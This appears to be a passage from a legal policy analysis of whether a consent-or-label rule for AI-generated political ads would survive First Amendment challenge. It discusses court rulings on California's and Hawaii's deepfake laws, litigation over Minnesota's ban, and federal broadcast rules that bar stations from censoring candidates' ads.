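Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech for its subject or message. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, and few laws pass this test. Courts apply a milder test, called exacting scrutiny, to campaign disclosure rules. The government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored, but not that it is the least restrictive option. Much of the dispute over AI labels is about which test applies.

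The best precedent for a label is *Citizens United* (2010). The case is famous for letting corporations spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the federal requirement that ads disclose who is responsible for them. The group that brought the case wanted to run 10- and 30-second ads for a film attacking Hillary Clinton, and objected to giving up four seconds of each to the spoken notice. The justices thought voters' interest in knowing who was speaking justified the burden. But an AI label goes beyond naming the speaker, and sponsors will resist it much harder.

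*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) makes a ban on fakes difficult. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime, because a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. The government can still punish some falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that the justices did not protect lies as fully as true speech. "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," he said.

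In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might still owe court costs. A state may generally require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind in commercial advertising, as long as the notice is not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court blocked notices that California required from pregnancy centres opposed to abortion. A centre with a two-word billboard would have had to surround those words with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. Political ads are not commercial speech, so courts may not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to a labelling law, but a short factual label such as "AI made this video" would be easier to defend than a long or loaded one.

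In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a public figure cannot win damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. *Hustler* magazine had published a mock liquor ad in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Nobody could have taken the ad for fact, and small print labeled it a parody. A consent rule is therefore most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge where it covers obvious caricatures.

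### California: a label that filled the screen

Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad on 26 July 2024 in which a cloned Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical news site The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble later brought challenges too.

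One of the bills, AB 2839, covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled against all of it the following August in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

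Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but he found that the law failed strict scrutiny. It penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it had not harmed them. He also found the test of likely harm too vague, and when he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, she took no position.

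The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video. Mendez found that it would often fill the screen, which "effectively rules out" making the video. He cited a 2019 appeals court decision against a health warning that would have covered 20 percent of each soft drink ad. He also wrote that a required label on satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but he replied that the remaining requirement would apply to jokes and not to fakes meant to deceive, which are more harmful.

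The order protects only the people and companies that sued. California did not appeal it, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom filed for several of the challengers. AB 502 meets some of Mendez's objections with its malice requirement, smaller label and narrower right to sue, but it still has a special label for satire, so a new challenge on that point would have a good chance.

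The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election posts that users reported. Mendez ruled against it in August 2025 without deciding the First Amendment question. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that he relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The challengers filed their reply in March 2026 and want the court to rule on the First Amendment as well. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, states in its territory won't be able to make platforms enforce a rule like Etzioni's. Congress still could, because it can amend Section 230.

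### Hawaii: label it or don't distribute it

Hawaii's Act 191 had nearly the same structure as Etzioni's rule. It banned recklessly distributing realistic fakes that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, but allowed any fake that carried a label. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels".

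Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the act on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect for that year's elections. In her *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she accepted the state's interest as compelling, as Mendez had. She treated the label as compelled speech subject to strict scrutiny, relying on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about social media companies.

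Park found that Hawaii had less restrictive options, including fact-checking, public education and existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a correction to catch up. The challengers' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation. The state's expert conceded that public education would work but said it would cost more than a ban. That did not help the state, because the Supreme Court does not let a government restrict speech to save effort.

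The act was also very broad. It covered any alteration by "digital technology", a term it did not define. The state's lawyer admitted that it applied to a private message seen by one person. A video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text, and an edited video also had to cite its original sources. Violations were crimes. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an "overly broad government response" (Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*).

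### Minnesota: no ruling on free speech yet

Minnesota's 2023 ban depends on consent, so a decision on it would be especially relevant to Etzioni's rule. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video, sued over the ban in September 2024. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

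The judges refused the injunction for reasons unrelated to whether the ban is constitutional. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for one, so they doubted that she needed it urgently, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. They found that Kohls had no standing (a personal stake that entitles someone to sue) because his video's title included the word "parody", so the ban did not cover it.

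In March, his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the title does not appear in the video itself and that the ban depends only on how realistic a fake is. The objection has some force, since people can copy a video without its title. But if the panel's reading stands, a satirist in Minnesota can gain protection by adding a word outside the video, a much lighter burden than the label in California or Hawaii.

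X sued separately in 2025. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled in the Kohls case but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she denied X's request for a ruling in its favour because X had not shown that the law could harm it, Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported.

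Minnesota has kept its law because of who sued and when, so we can infer little from the result about how a consent rule would fare. One bad sign for the state is that in 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down an earlier Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions. The judges preferred counterspeech, meaning true speech in reply.

### How a consent rule compares

The table compares the California and Hawaii laws with Etzioni's rule on the features that mattered in court.

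| Feature | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Etzioni's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid posts | Covered | Covered | Not covered, if "ad" means a paid ad |
| Prediction of harm to a candidate or election | Required | Required | Not required |
| Who could sue | Any recipient, among others | Officials, people shown, candidates, voter groups | Not specified |
| Size of label | Often the whole screen | As large as the largest text | Not specified |
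| Satire | Exempt only with a label | No exemption | No exemption |
| Special treatment | Candidates showing themselves, broadcasters, websites | Broadcasters, online services | Ads whose subjects agreed |

Limiting the rule to paid ads would be its biggest advantage. Satirists posting on their own accounts defeated the California and Hawaii laws, and Mendez stressed their "explicitly creative context" when he refused to treat the label like a campaign finance notice. A Senate campaign buying airtime already has to include such notices, so a court could distinguish the cases. It might not, because Mendez also wrote that he would have applied strict scrutiny even in a campaign finance setting. The September ruling against Montana's label law is another reason for doubt.

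Dropping the prediction of harm would also help against a challenge for vagueness, since consent is easy to document.

The consent test has its own weakness because candidates agree to flattering fakes but not to hostile ones. Park noted that Hawaii's law was neutral on its face but would probably work against criticism, since nobody sues over a fake that helps them. Challengers would make the same argument against a consent rule. The best answer is that the rule also covers praise, so a PAC that invents a glowing speech for its favourite candidate without permission would have to label the ad.

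Older law on likenesses gives the proposal some further support. *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (Cyberlaw Clinic, 2025) reports that Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic helped EPIC, the privacy group, defend AB 2839 in court. According to Mendez's order, EPIC argued that AB 2839 resembled older rules against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly". A consent rule is closer to those older rules, although they mainly concern commerce.

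### Is defamation law enough?

Mendez and Park pointed to defamation law as a less restrictive alternative. A politician who sues must show that the ad made a false statement of fact that damaged their reputation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), they must also prove "actual malice", the same knowing or reckless falsehood that AB 502 requires.

A deepfake makes actual malice easier to prove, because a sponsor that had software invent a speech knows that nobody gave it. But in *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an altered quotation shows actual malice only if the change materially alters the meaning. James Talarico would therefore have a weak case against the Republican committee's reading of his real posts, apart from the invented asides. He would have a better case against Ken Paxton's fake sermon, but the two sides could argue for months about how far each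 line departs from what he said. Mike Mazzei would have to persuade a court that a fake hug with Hillary Clinton damaged his reputation and that viewers believed it happened.

Libel suits also come too late. They usually take a year or more, and courts rarely forbid publication before a trial. Damages paid in 2028 would not undo the effect of a false ad from October 2026. Neither judge explained how a target could get relief before the vote. Counterspeech is faster, but it costs money and does little against a fake released in the last two days of a campaign.

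### What stations may refuse

Even if a labelling duty is constitutional, federal broadcast law prevents stations from enforcing "or doesn't air" against many candidates. Section 315 of the Communications Act requires a station that lets one candidate use its airtime to give rivals for the same office an equal opportunity. It also gives the station "no power of censorship" over what the candidates broadcast. Another section requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. A station may decline to sell time in a state or local race, but once it sells time to one candidate, the ban on censorship applies.

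These protections cover ads that include the sponsoring candidate's own voice or picture. A federal candidate's television ad normally meets this condition because of its "I approved this message" statement.

The ban on stations censoring candidates' ads is strict. In 1992 Daniel Becker, a candidate for Congress in Georgia, bought time for ads with graphic pictures of aborted fetuses. The FCC said stations could move such ads to hours when fewer children were watching. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 1996, partly because candidates would feel pressure to soften their ads to keep stations from moving them.

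Stations may not censor candidates' broadcasts. In return, they are immune from liability for what candidates say, though the candidates themselves are not. In 1956 A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate in North Dakota, accused a farmers' union on the station WDAY of plotting to set up a Soviet-style organisation in the state. The station had warned him that the speech might be libellous but thought it had to air it. The union sued both Townley and the station. In 1959 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the station could not have censored Townley and so could not be liable for what he said.

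Outside groups have no such right to airtime. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a station may refuse to sell them time for political messages. A station that accepts their ads has no immunity, which gives the target of an ad some leverage. The target's lawyer can send the station proof that the footage is fake. If the station keeps running the ad, a court could find that it knew the footage was fake.

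The rules differ for other media:

- **Cable and satellite.** The ban on censorship covers candidate ads that a local cable system inserts into its channels, and those on satellite television. The FCC has never clearly settled whether it covers national cable networks.
- **Streaming and online.** Section 315 does not apply to streaming services, websites or social media. They may refuse any political ad, and Section 230 generally protects them from liability for ads they carry.

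### The same fake in two ads

Suppose Dana Cole is running for the Senate against Luis Ortega. Her campaign makes an ad with AI footage of Ortega promising to close the county hospital. He never said it and did not agree to the footage, and the ad has no AI label. Cole appears at the end to approve it. A PAC then buys time for an ad with the same footage, without Cole's involvement. The table covers the case where no valid state law bans the fake.

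| Who might stop it | Cole's ad | The PAC's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Local TV station | Must run it uncut | May refuse it |
| Local cable system | Can't censor it once it has sold her time | May refuse it |
| Streaming service or platform | May refuse it | May refuse it |
| FCC | Has no rule against the fake and can't let a station censor it | Has no rule against the fake |
| Ortega, in court | Could win damages from Cole later, but not from the station | Could win damages from the PAC later, and perhaps from the station |

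Oddly, a station must air a fake when the candidate who benefits most from it pays, but can reject it when an outsider pays. Any Texas station that sold Paxton time would also have had to air his "King James."

A state can't fix this, because federal law overrides a state order to censor a candidate. Hawaii exempted broadcasters from Act 191, and AB 502 exempts stations that have to carry an ad. For Etzioni's rule to cover Cole's ad on television, Congress would have to let stations refuse a candidate's ad that lacks a required label, and make a matching exception to the access rule. Congress should also keep the WDAY immunity for a station that relies in good faith on the sponsor's signed statement about consent. Otherwise stations would face lawsuits from targets over ads they wrongly aired and from candidates over ads they wrongly refused.

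Current law allows a station to choose to refuse the PAC's ad. But if Congress ordered stations to refuse it, the First Amendment would apply because the government would be restricting the ad.

Congress could instead leave the ban on censorship alone and treat a missing AI label like a missing approval statement, for which a candidate can lose the discounted ad rate. But a rich campaign could pay the higher price, and outside groups don't get the discount, so the law would need a fine for them instead. Congress could also require stations to add the label. Stations already have to add a notice of who paid for an ad if it's missing, and the FCC doesn't treat that as censorship.

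### The free-speech objection and the reply

Civil-liberties groups argue that labels and bans both let officials help decide what is true in politics. Belanger reported that Jeff Kosseff of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, called California's law "a clear violation of the First Amendment". Two free-expression groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom, support the challengers in the Ninth Circuit. Satirists add that parody works by resembling the original, so an on-screen notice changes the work. They also fear selective enforcement, and the governor's attack on Kohls's video gives them reason to.

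Defenders reply that the label is ordinary election disclosure. California argued this before Mendez, and it fits Public Citizen's view that viewers have a right to know when an ad uses AI. Voters can't assess an ad properly if they are wrong about whether its main evidence is real. A label also adds information without changing the sponsor's own words and pictures. The argument is strong for a paid attack ad with lifelike footage, where *Citizens United* is a close comparison, but much weaker for a satirist's unpaid post, since such posts have never had to carry a campaign finance notice.

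### The version with the best chance

The most legally defensible version would apply only to paid ads by candidates, parties and PACs, and only to realistic depictions. That would exclude most satire, which the California and Hawaii laws were struck down for restricting. Sponsors would be responsible for complying and would face a fine or lose an advertising discount if they didn't. No official would decide in advance whether an ad could run. The "or doesn't air" part of the proposal would be optional. Platforms could refuse ads that broke the rule, and stations could refuse such ads from outside groups.

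The label should be one short factual line. AB 502 and the existing federal notice use text 4 percent of the screen's height. A single line at that size takes up about 5 percent of the picture even if it runs the full width, well below the 20 percent that led a court to block the soft drink warning. Washington and New York still require letters as large as the largest other text, a kind of requirement that failed in California and Hawaii, so their laws are more vulnerable to challenge. Requiring a small label for as long as the fake is on screen is probably defensible, but no court has approved this for political ads.

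This version would probably survive exacting scrutiny but would more likely fail under strict scrutiny, which district judges in the Ninth Circuit have so far applied. A rule for broadcast ads alone would not cover online ads, but courts might review it more leniently, because since 1969 the Supreme Court has allowed more regulation of broadcasters on the ground that frequencies are scarce.

Lawmakers can improve a rule's chances in court by gathering evidence before they vote. Park noted that the legislative history did not show whether Hawaii's lawmakers had considered less restrictive options. A legislature could test fact-checks and public education against labels. If it found that fact-checks and public education reached too few voters in time, it could offer courts evidence that neither Hawaii nor California could.
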